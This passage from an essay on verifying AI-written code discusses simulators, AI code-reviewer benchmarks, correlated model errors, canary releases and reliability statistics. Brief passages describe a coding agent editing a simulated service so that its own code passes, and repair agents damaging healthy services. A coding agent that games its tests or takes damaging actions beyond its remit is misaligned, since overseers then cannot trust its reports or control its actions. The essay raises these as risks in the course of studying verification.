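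Here *s* is zero. If *S* were 3 in a million, the chance of seeing no failure in a million independent runs would be about 5%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that *S* is below that. But suppose the copy behaves differently from the real service in 1% of cases. The program might fail in all of those cases, which would make the real failure rate about 1%, or 10,000 in a million, and even a billion more clean runs against the copy wouldn't rule this out.

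Small differences between a simulated service and the real one add up over a long scenario. If a scenario makes 20 requests and the simulated service answers one request in 2,000 wrongly, about 1% of scenarios will include a wrong answer. The share of scenarios that give a wrong test result may be lower, because many differences are harmless.

Measuring how often a copy's replies differ from the real service's requires access to the real service. If a team sends 300 randomly chosen requests to both and every pair of replies matches, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such requests would get different replies. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes three million matching replies. At one request per second, that would mean more than a month of continuous traffic, and it would run into the same usage limits the copies were meant to avoid.

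A simulator can also differ from the world in its mix of cases. TigerBeetle's simulated customers never made a kind of query that real customers could make. FoundationDB's simulator causes far more crashes than a real data centre would, so its failure rate was never meant to predict the real one. The extra crashes do no harm when the aim is to find faults. A failed run is much easier to interpret than one without failures, because a developer can look at the sequence of events, decide whether it could really happen, and fix the fault without knowing how likely it is.

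### Cars in simulated traffic

Developers of automated cars have a particularly strong reason to use simulation, because dangerous situations are rare on real roads. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher, and that result might not hold for a new version of the software.

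Adding simulated miles can't establish that a self-driving car has a very low failure rate, because nobody could check the simulator closely enough to trust the result. But a simulator can show how the car handles particular dangers, and developers can compare some of these simulations with reality. They record a manoeuvre on a test track or road, rebuild it in the simulator, and run the same driving software. They then check whether the simulated car begins to brake at the same moment and stops at the same distance from a pedestrian. A close match on dry roads is little evidence that the simulator is accurate for icy ones.

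Another problem with replaying recorded traffic is that the other cars don't react to the software being tested. If the software brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the car behind still follows its recorded path and may hit the test car, although a real driver would have slowed down. Developers can replace the recording with simulated drivers who react, but these are models of people and also need to be checked against real drivers. A recording of Slack has the same weakness, because it contains no replies to requests that were not made during the recording.

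The European Union's regulation on approving fully automated vehicles (2022/1426) lets manufacturers use simulated tests as evidence if they show that their simulation tools are credible. The assessment covers what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, how sound their data and algorithms are, what training their users need, and whether they suit the purpose. Manufacturers also have to define measures for comparing the vehicle's simulated and real behaviour, and describe the remaining uncertainty. StrongDM's customers could reasonably ask for the same information about its copy of Okta.

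### Keeping the copy accurate

Machines can do much of this comparison. A script can send the same harmless requests to the copy and the real service every night and report any differences. It can also record the real service's replies during normal use and check whether the copy would have replied the same way. A coding agent can then correct the copy, much as Paradigm's agent corrects its description of Solidity whenever an entrant finds a mismatch. Regular checks matter because changes to the service can make an accurate copy wrong.

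*Simthesizer* (2026) proposes using coding agents to update simulators of the systems that run large language models. These systems change so fast that developers struggle to update the simulators by hand. The design limits each agent's changes to separate components. Even so, an agent's addition can run and produce plausible results while omitting something that strongly affects performance, so the paper calls for separate checks that the simulation still behaves correctly.

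The agent that writes the product shouldn't be free to edit the simulated service. Otherwise it could change the simulation until its own code passed, which is another way of gaming the tests. Comparing the simulation with the live service would expose this, but only for the requests included in the comparison.

Simulating rare failures is harder to automate, because a year of recordings may not contain a serious outage, and customers can't ask Okta to shut down a data centre for a test. One solution is to make the simulation harsher than reality. For example, if the simulated network can delay, lose, repeat or reorder any message, the team doesn't need to know how often the real network does. A program that handles every combination of these faults will also handle the real network, as long as the real network does nothing else.

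A person or a program still has to list the possible failures. A language model could suggest many of them from documentation and published reports of outages. For the clinic, the list should include the case where a telephone company gives a former patient's number to a new customer. The service would then confirm that the text arrived on time, even though a stranger read it.

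## AI models that judge AI-written code

StrongDM has an AI model judge whether each simulated run would satisfy the user. Models can also read code and judge directly whether it is correct. If their judgement became good enough, developers might be able to rely on models for all verification, without separate checkers or human reviewers.

This claim has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, a model does the verification but relies on external checkers. To verify the bill-splitting function, it would write properties, run a tool that tests them on a million bills, and work out what any failures mean. The xv6 agents used a proof checker in this way, and Carlini's agents used GCC. Participants at the round tables described by Roychoudhury and colleagues expected something similar. They thought manual review had become an unreliable safeguard, because developers accept AI-written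 code with little scrutiny, and that trust would come to depend mainly on evidence a machine can check.

In the strong form of this approach, the only verification is a model reading the function and judging whether it is correct, without tests or proofs.

The weak form also depends on the model's judgement, since the model chooses what to test and decides whether a failure matters. At Meta, most of the suspicious changes that reached engineers were false alarms, even after language models had filtered them. But once a test has run, a person or another program can check the result for places where the model misread it.

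### Why finding a fault can be easier than writing the code

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) argues that writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while refuting a faulty one usually takes a few good guesses about what might be wrong and a check of each. For example, a reviewer can show that a bill-splitting function is faulty by finding one bill it splits wrongly, whereas the function's author had to get every bill right. The code reviewer that the team trained at OpenAI caught a large share of known serious faults with only a small fraction of the computation used to write the code.

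The advantage shrinks when the reviewer has to show that a change has no faults, because no single example can prove that. To approve the change, the reviewer has to check everything the author might have got wrong. The reviewer may also have to rediscover things the author knew, such as how a distant part of the program uses the function.

### How an AI reviewer works

The simplest AI reviewers see only the diff, which lists the lines that a change adds and removes. This is fast, but they can't see the rest of the program. When Trębacz and colleagues let GPT-5 search the whole project and run code, it caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms.

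*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) recorded how ten models worked as code-review agents. Each agent received a copy of the project, the proposed change, and its author's title and description. It usually began with the diff and the project's history, then spent most of its time opening and searching files. Finally, it listed its findings, most serious first.

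Only about 8% of the agents' steps involved running code, though running it can settle questions that reading leaves open. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 installed the tools needed to build a project and showed that a library file was missing from the published program. *CR-Bench* (2026) reports that none of the four agents it tested caught any memory faults, which usually show up only in a record of the program running.

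### How many faults AI reviewers catch

To test AI code reviewers, Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 faults from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the change was merged, and the other half were found afterwards. Each agent reviewed the change that introduced the fault without being told that it contained one. A fault counted as caught if it was among the agent's top five findings.

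| Model | Faults people caught before the merge | Faults people found after the merge |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 59.1% | 36.4% |

Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% overall, and each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, caught 47.7%, so these figures will probably be out of date soon.

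The best agent caught 64.2% of the faults that human reviewers had missed, but it failed to catch a fifth of those they had found. Yang and colleagues calculate that reviewers and the agent together would catch 82.1% of the faults in the benchmark, which is the half that reviewers caught plus 64.2% of the other half. This figure depends on the benchmark's even split between caught and missed faults, which doesn't measure the share that people catch in ordinary work. The benchmark also excludes faults that nobody has noticed.

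The agents did much worse on 800 tasks from two private repositories at one large company, with drops of up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the faults in the private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, but this difference explained only about a fifth of the gap. Yang and colleagues suspect that the private code requires specialist knowledge that the models never learned. The models may also have seen some of the open-source projects in training.

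Agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the fault in only 56.2%. Some accepted the author's account of the code. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, the description and a code comment both described what a condition was supposed to do, but the code did something else, and every model approved the change. This mistake is worrying in a reviewer of AI-written code, because a coding agent can write a convincing description of code that doesn't work.

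The agents had more difficulty with large changes and with changes that mixed code with tests or configuration. They were better than people at catching severe faults but worse at noticing code that would be hard to maintain. Yang and colleagues conclude that teams can skip human review only for narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm.

Each of these tasks involved a single review, but in practice the author often revises the code and the reviewer checks it again. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tests this with 2,269 tasks taken from multi-round reviews, and reports high rates of both false alarms and missed faults.

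### What false alarms cost

The benchmark by Yang and colleagues doesn't measure false alarms, which matter because developers stop reading a tool that often wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let their reviewer miss some faults so that more of its comments would be right. They want each comment to be worth more than it costs:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

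Suppose a reviewer's comment has a 60% chance of being right, takes five minutes to check, and wastes another ten minutes if it is wrong. If missing the fault would have wasted an hour, the comment saves 0.6 × 60 − 5 − 0.4 × 10 = 27 minutes on average. If the fault is a typo that would have wasted only two minutes, the comment loses about eight minutes on average, and the reviewer should leave it out.

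Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The company reported this figure itself, and it is only a rough guide to accuracy, because a programmer can ignore a correct comment or follow a wrong one. Other studies found less benefit. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved them no time. They also cite a study of 4,335 pull requests by Cihan and colleagues, in which developers acted on many automated comments but took longer on average to close each pull request.

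False alarms are hard to define in benchmarks of AI code reviewers. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) uses human reviewers' comments on 350 pull requests as the correct answers, so an AI reviewer may get no credit for finding a real fault that the humans missed. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) also accepts other valid suggestions, but it uses a language model to judge validity, and different models give the same comments different scores.

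A more dependable approach is to require evidence with each finding. SRLabs, a security auditing firm, recommends in *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* asking for a small example that reproduces the problem, a test that fails, or an argument showing how an attacker could reach the weak point. A computer can run the example or the test, so the finding can be checked without relying on the model's opinion. SRLabs sells audits, so it has an interest in saying that AI findings need expert review, but the advice would make sense for any reviewer.

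### When a model reviews its own code

OpenAI's reviewer and its coding agent, Codex, are the same underlying model given different tasks. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of the comments on Codex-written pull requests and 53% of those on human-written ones.

Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on known faults from OpenAI's own code. It caught a smaller share of the faults in Codex-written code than in the rest, and its performance on Codex-written code fell faster when it had less time to reason. They still consider it about equally effective on both kinds of code so far.

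The gap might come from blind spots that the writer and reviewer share, or Codex may have been working on different kinds of task. The test can't show which, because its known faults were all pointed out by an earlier AI reviewer and then confirmed by people. It would not include a fault that OpenAI's reviewers never notice, and those faults matter most to the strong form of the claim.

A model may also overrate code that resembles its own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that language models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

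In a test by Yang and colleagues, combining reviews by models from two developers caught only slightly more faults than a single review. One review by GPT-5.6 Sol caught 57.3% of the faults, three of its reviews combined caught 60.8%, and combined reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 caught 59.8%. Either combination more than tripled the cost. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive list of findings caught about 62.7% at almost no extra cost. The test was limited because two of the three models came from OpenAI, but it gives no evidence that adding another company's model would catch most of the faults a single model misses.

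### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, a way to guard against mistakes in any one program. Separate teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the answer that most of them give. This works very well if the teams make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that determines whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

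Six of the versions never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99% of the tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two of the tests, eight versions failed.

Some students made the same mistake without talking to each other. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not after a computer has rounded the numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical methods, because the specification was clear on these points.

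Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result of their experiment might not hold for other programs. Some advocates of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and the two answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using five coding tools, a range of models and three programming languages. Of the resulting versions, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, at least two versions failed on the same test 429 times, compared with an expected 115.

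The most common mistake was in the part of the program that decides whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle is sometimes enough. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Different tools made this mistake in different languages.

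Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. But more than half of the failures by single versions came from one very poor version, which two better versions could easily outvote. Voting can't correct the mistake about circles when two of the three versions make it.

### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why separate teams aren't enough. Some inputs are harder than others, so even programs written independently tend to fail on the same ones. They described this with a function θ, the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on a particular input.

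The same reasoning applies to code review. Let θ be the chance that a reviewer misses a particular fault. If two similar reviewers work separately, both miss that fault with probability θ². Averaged over all faults, this gives

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over faults, and Var(θ) measures how much the chance of a miss varies between faults. Multiplying the two reviewers' miss rates gives the right answer only when this variance is zero, meaning every fault is equally easy to miss.

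| Chance of missing each fault | One reviewer misses | Both reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for every fault | 10% | 1% |
| 20% for half the faults, zero for the rest | 10% | 2% |
| 100% for a tenth of the faults, zero for the rest | 10% | 10% |

If two reviewers miss the same 10% of faults, the second catches nothing the first missed. A team that measured only one reviewer would see a 10% miss rate whether or not both missed the same faults, so it could not tell how much a second would help.

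The experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that θ varies a great deal from fault to fault. GPT-5.6 Sol missed 42.7% of the faults. If every fault had the same chance of escaping, three separate reviews would have missed only 0.427<sup>3</sup>, or about 8%, but the three combined reviews missed 39%. Part of the difference may arise because the agent that combined the reviews discarded some correct findings or ranked them below the top five. But the reviews still missed about 36% when the top ten findings counted, so the model probably misses many of the same faults each time.

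Pairing an AI reviewer with a different kind of checker can catch more faults than the formula predicts. Suppose the AI reviewer misses 20% of timing faults and no arithmetic faults, while a testing tool misses 20% of arithmetic faults and no timing faults. If half the faults are in timing and half in arithmetic, each checker misses 10% of them, but together they miss none.

Repairs can make similar checkers less useful. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the model to programs that people continue to debug, which makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. The same could happen in code review. Once an AI reviewer has removed the faults it finds easily, a similar reviewer is more likely to miss those that remain.

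### How similar language models' mistakes are

For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models, most of them small or fairly old, write programs for 224 problems. The share of program pairs that failed together significantly more often than expected by chance was 65.9% on ordinary inputs and 71.8% on unusual ones, such as the largest allowed number. Voting among five programs from a mix of models produced 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% when all five came from the same model.

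Better models may share more mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The two models agreed more often if both were accurate or came from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike* also found that models' errors became more similar as their abilities improved.

Different AI models also tend to make similar errors outside code and multiple-choice questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

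None of these four papers measured code review. A model that makes a mistake when writing a program might still detect the same mistake in another model's code. *PBT-Bench* gives some reason for optimism because the models together exposed almost every planted fault, although they did so by running tests. Different people can also make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's students did. A human reviewer is most valuable for catching faults that models miss. People are good at spotting code that will be hard to maintain, which suggests that people and models don't miss all the same faults.

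### What would support the strong form

A model that could replace every other check would need to estimate its own error rate accurately. If it approves 10,000 changes and gives each a 0.1% chance of containing a serious fault, about ten should have one. If people find 50, the model is overconfident. If they find two, it might mean that the model overestimates the risk or that nobody has looked hard enough, so a team would have to examine a random sample of approved changes very thoroughly.

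The model's stated confidence would also have to remain accurate on new kinds of software. Accuracy on popular open-source projects is weak evidence of this, as the drop on the private repositories shows. A better test would use programs written after the model's training, from fields and companies whose code its developers had not used to tune it.

A model's judgement would be enough to verify code only if outside checks added nothing to it. To test this, a team would wait until the model had approved a change, then run tests, attempt proofs and ask people to review it, without letting the model revise its verdict. The model would fail if these checks kept finding serious faults more often than it had predicted. Claude Opus 5 would currently fail, because human reviewers have caught many faults that it missed.

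To support the strong form, a model would have to judge code without running it, because a model that runs tests first is evidence for the weak form. Teams have little reason to forbid a quick test, so the strong form matters mostly where a good outside check takes a lot of time or computing power, or doesn't exist.

For software that people's lives depend on, it may be impossible to collect enough evidence that a model's approvals can be trusted. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independent failures at the very low failure rates such software needs. A model's approvals raise a similar difficulty, because it would take about three million approvals without a fatal fault to show that the rate of fatal faults is below one in a million.

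## Release in small steps, with automatic monitoring and rollback

Developers can also learn how a program behaves in use by giving a new version to a few users and measuring the results. If the results get worse, they can withdraw it. Software can carry out each of these steps.

### A release in stages

Suppose a company runs the reminder program for 1,000 clinics and has written a new version. A staged release could go like this:

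1. A release tool gives the new version to 50 clinics, or 5% of the total. Engineers call this group the canary, after the birds that miners used to detect gas. The other clinics keep the old version and serve as the control group.
2. A monitoring program records the same measurements for both groups, such as how many requests to the telephone company fail and how long they take.
3. A statistical test checks whether the new version is doing worse than chance would explain.
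4. If it is, the tool puts the 50 clinics back on the old version or alerts an engineer. Otherwise it extends the release to perhaps 200 clinics, compares again, and continues until every clinic has the new version.

Google's *Canarying Releases* gives an example of a faulty version that fails on 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. An engineer watching the whole service might not notice such a small rise, so the tool has to measure the old and new versions separately.

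The company also has to measure both versions at the same time. If it replaced every copy on Monday and compared the results with the weekend's, it could mistake the start of the working week for an effect of the new version. Releasing at a quiet hour can hide faults that appear only under heavy load. The two versions may also affect each other. If the new version overloads a shared database, the old version slows down too and the comparison shows little difference. Google therefore recommends also checking fixed limits, such as a maximum error rate for the whole service.

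### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the old version fails on 0.1% of requests, and the canary handles 10,000 requests in the first stage. If the new version is equally good, it should fail about 10 times. If the tool withdraws any version that fails 20 times or more, it will withdraw an equally good version about 0.35% of the time by chance. A version that fails three times as often should produce about 30 failures, and the tool will catch it about 98% of the time. But a version that fails only 10% more often should produce about 11 failures, and it will get through 99% of the time.

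A lower threshold would catch smaller problems but cause more false alarms. At a company that makes 200,000 changes a day, even a false-alarm rate of 0.35% would stop about 700 harmless ones. Repeated checking makes this worse, because a tool that checks the results every minute gives chance variation many opportunities to trigger a false alarm. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes staged releases that use sequential tests, which are statistical tests designed for repeated checks as data accumulates. It also explains why the method is harder to use with robots. A website can send 5% of its visitors to a new version, but a robot has only one body, so the new version has to run in a simulator alongside the old one.

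### Automatic verdicts at Google

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes how Google automated the comparison. Its release tools request an evaluation of each change from a central service, which returns a pass or fail after analysing at least five minutes of data. A change fails if any check fails. The service evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes every day, far too many for people to examine.

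Engineers don't have to choose the statistical tests, because the service learns from earlier releases how each program normally behaves and ignores differences that are typical for it. But if an engineer keeps retrying a dangerous release, the service eventually treats the dangerous behaviour as normal and stops reporting it. Engineers have also ignored a correct warning and released a broken version.

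Davidovič and Beyer found the service's benefit hard to measure, since nobody knows how bad a prevented outage would have been, but they estimate that it has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages. They also report noticeably more such outages among teams that didn't use it, though those teams may have differed in other ways. The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*. CloudKitchens, which runs kitchens for food delivery, puts over 80% of its service releases through a canary. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, recommends canary releases as a way to stop faulty AI-written code from reaching customers.

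People still have to decide what to measure. Davidovič and Beyer write that good measures of a program's health are "surprisingly rare", and that teams usually get better results from a few strong measures than from everything a program can report. A version that takes twice as long but gives much better answers would fail a speed check, and somebody would have to decide whether the delay was worthwhile.

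### Agents that release and repair software

*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) proposes letting AI agents make more of these decisions. An agent would decide, within written limits, when to extend or withdraw a canary release, and would gain authority in stages. Most results so far come from agents doing a related job, repairing services that have already failed.

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) tested this by deliberately causing failures in 500 trials. It compared fixed repair rules, a language model acting directly, and GuardedAct, which limits the model to certain kinds of action and tries each action in an isolated copy first.

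| Method | Trials in which the system recovered | Healthy services damaged by the repair |
|---|---|---|
| **Language model acting directly** | 64% | 25.6% |
| **Fixed rules** | 66% | 19.8% |
| **GuardedAct** | 87.4% | 5.2% |

When its actions were limited but not tested first, the model still damaged 14.2% of healthy services, so the trial run seems to have made a large difference. But a service counted as healthy if it answered quickly with few errors for three checks in a row, ten seconds apart. A service that quickly returned wrong data could have passed.

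*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes agents that repair faults in a very large computer network. The system runs a fixed set of safety checks on every plan before the agents carry it out, and reverses repairs that go wrong. The paper reports no critical incidents, but this result is self-reported. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) says that most automatic repair systems still depend on manual approval or narrow rules, because models can easily propose a repair but it is hard to know whether it is safe to run.

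*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) says an agent that can change itself shouldn't do so during its own canary release, because the version under observation would no longer be the one that passed the earlier checks.

### How much failure-free running proves

Canary releases find common faults quickly, but rare faults take much longer to appear. If a program has a chance *p* of failing on each run, the chance that it completes *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives

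*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

After *n* runs without a failure, a team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For example, if the program sends 3,000 reminders without a duplicate, the team can be 95% confident that it duplicates fewer than one in 1,000. That is probably good enough for a reminder program. A thousand clinics would send 3,000 reminders in a morning.

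It is nowhere near enough for the software that flies an airliner. The usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours, or 342,000 years, of operation without a failure. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that the requirement isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

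Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) reaches the same conclusion by calculating how long a tester would wait to see a failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the average wait is more than 1.1 million years.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what an observer should expect after a period without failures. If the observer has no other reason to trust the program, and it has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours is

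*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%.

Repairing each fault as it appears helps less and less over time, because the common faults appear first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so earlier hours without a failure are weaker evidence that the repaired program is reliable. This is a particular problem when coding agents change a program many times a day, since no version runs for long. Human approval doesn't solve it, because it adds no hours of operation.

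### Many copies and earlier evidence

Running more copies shortens the wait. Running day and night, 10,000 copies take 34 years to accumulate three billion hours, and a million copies take about four months. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years on one machine would appear about twice a year across 10,000 machines. But the copies have to run the same version under the conditions that matter, and their users bear the risk in the meantime. If the failure rate were exactly one per billion hours, users would experience about three failures in three billion hours. Butler and Finelli thought that tests of life-critical systems could rarely use more than ten copies because the equipment is expensive.

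Evidence from before the release, including proofs, can help much more. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the chance that an aircraft's software completes *n* flights without a failure as

*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Here *c* is the probability that the software contains no fault that could cause the failure, and *p* is the chance of failure on each flight if it contains one. As the number of flights grows, the second part shrinks but *c* stays the same.

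Suppose a proof and other checks justify setting *c* at 90%, and the aircraft then completes 1,000 test flights without a failure. Even with the worst possible value of *p*, the chance that the next 1,000 flights will also be free of failures is about 97%, compared with 50% for the observer who had no other reason to trust the software. Over a billion flights, this worst-case chance falls towards 90%.

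Rushby and colleagues suggest that regulators initially need only enough confidence for perhaps six months of flights with a few aircraft, rather than for a whole fleet's lifetime. If those flights go well, they provide evidence for flying a larger fleet for the next six months, and the release continues in stages over years. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes similar work by Bishop and colleagues on automated cars.

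Operating experience from one setting counts for less in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios in an old setting can replace only about 120 in a new one.

The value of *c* is hard to justify because the description behind a proof may be wrong. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. For lean-zip, a high value might be reasonable for the proved compression code but not for the unproved archive code.

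Another option is to avoid needing such reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines for nuclear power stations, under which designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. The station then needs separate safety mechanisms. About 30,000 realistic tests without a failure would be enough to support that figure.

### What rollback cannot undo and monitors cannot see

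Putting the old version back doesn't reverse what the new one has already done. Google notes that its calculation of a canary's benefits covers a service's availability but not incidents such as a data leak. If a new version of the reminder program includes the reason for each visit in its texts, it may violate the privacy of patients at 50 clinics before anyone can react. The monitor probably wouldn't detect the problem, because all the texts would arrive on time.

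The company could reduce this risk by giving the new version a copy of each day's appointments and having it write the messages without sending them. A program could then compare them with the old version's messages and report the added text. Google calls this technique traffic teeing. It can prevent some irreversible harm, but it can't show how patients would respond to the new messages, because they never receive them.

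A short canary release also misses rare events. One that starts on Tuesday and reaches every clinic by Thursday doesn't cover a weekend or the night the clocks change, when a reminder due 24 hours before an appointment might arrive an hour early or late.

Some effects take time to measure. Suppose patients normally miss 10% of appointments, and the new version raises this to 11%. The canary clinics would need about 8,000 appointments to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With 40 appointments a day at each of the 50 clinics, that takes four working days, compared with a few minutes for a crash, and differences between clinics would make it take longer.

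The comparison also can't reveal a fault that both versions share. If both text the Monday patients on Sunday, the new version looks no worse than the old one. But the company could use the same method to test whether the timing matters, by sending Monday's reminders on Friday at half the clinics and comparing the numbers of missed appointments. This would automate a good part of validation. A person or an AI model would still have to think of the experiment, and the clinics would have to agree that missed appointments are what they care about.

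No amount of monitoring helps if nobody records the outcome, as may happen when a text to a shared phone discloses a visit.

### One operator and her agents

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) examines a healthcare business whose platform depended heavily on automatic checks. Coding agents built the platform under the direction of an operator with no formal training in software engineering. The platform helped with note-taking, scheduling and payroll, and handled backups, audits and access control. The operator could not have written it herself, and could not realistically supervise the agents by reading all the code. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and, where they could, checked her account against six months of project records.

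For each change, she described the feature she wanted and approved or revised an agent's plan. The agent wrote the code, the project's tests ran, and a second agent reviewed the change without seeing the first one's conversation. She tried the result on a private copy of the platform before deciding whether to release it. Occasionally she had new agents inspect larger parts of the system. For difficult decisions, she put the same question separately to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The agents that wrote and reviewed the code all used Anthropic's models, so they may have missed the same kinds of errors.

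No change reached the live platform without the operator's explicit approval, and the agents had no access to its live data. An agent could suggest a lesson for later sessions to follow, but she decided whether to keep it. She didn't trust a test merely because it passed, so the team of agents deliberately recreated faults to check that the tests would fail.

This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she intended, but less well for things she could learn only from other software. Several backup monitors checked that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. A script could check this more directly by restoring the backup on a spare machine every night and comparing the records.

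An audit also stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. If 10 of 100 checks never ran and 88 of the other 90 passed, such a report would show a pass rate of 98%, although only 88 of the 100 checks passed. Comparing the results with a list of the checks that should have run would reveal the missing ones.

Ferris and Bonilla compared the platform's checks with three lists of common security weaknesses and the security rules in American health-privacy law. The existing checks covered 69 of the 84 relevant items, although nobody had consulted these references when creating the checks. This is encouraging, but the agents' models may have learned the public standards in training, and having a check for an item doesn't mean that the check works.

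The study covers one platform and one operator, who helped create the system she describes. It doesn't compare her method with ordinary development, so it can't show whether her approvals or the agents' reviews reduced the number of faults. It also doesn't establish that the platform was secure or complied with the law. The recorded failures are stronger evidence because they show specific ways automatic supervision can go wrong.

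In the most serious one, a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure. It kept triggering automatic repairs, which disrupted the service. Ferris and Bonilla conclude that the actions a check can trigger should be limited enough that a wrong result can't immediately cause harm. Here, a rule that allowed one automatic repair and then alerted the operator would probably have contained the damage, even with the faulty monitor still running.

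## When rules let a tool's verdict replace a person's

The operator of the healthcare platform chose to approve every release herself. In some industries, a regulator decides who must check software and when a tool may do it instead. Civil aviation has unusually detailed rules about this.

### Who checks aircraft software

Developers of aircraft software normally follow a standard called DO-178C to get it approved. The standard sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a fault could have on the aircraft, according to *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA report for the American regulator, the FAA. Level A is the most critical, and Level E has no requirements.

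For Levels A and B, the standard requires many of the checks to be independent, meaning that someone other than the developer does them. It also lets a tool take that person's place. The checks overlap so that one can catch what another misses. For example, one engineer might read the code to compare it with its requirements before another engineer tests it.

*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. It also reports that nobody had died since 1992, when the previous version of the standard came out, because aircraft software failed to implement its requirements. That record leaves out accidents caused by faulty requirements, the kind that worried Leveson.

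### Qualifying a tool

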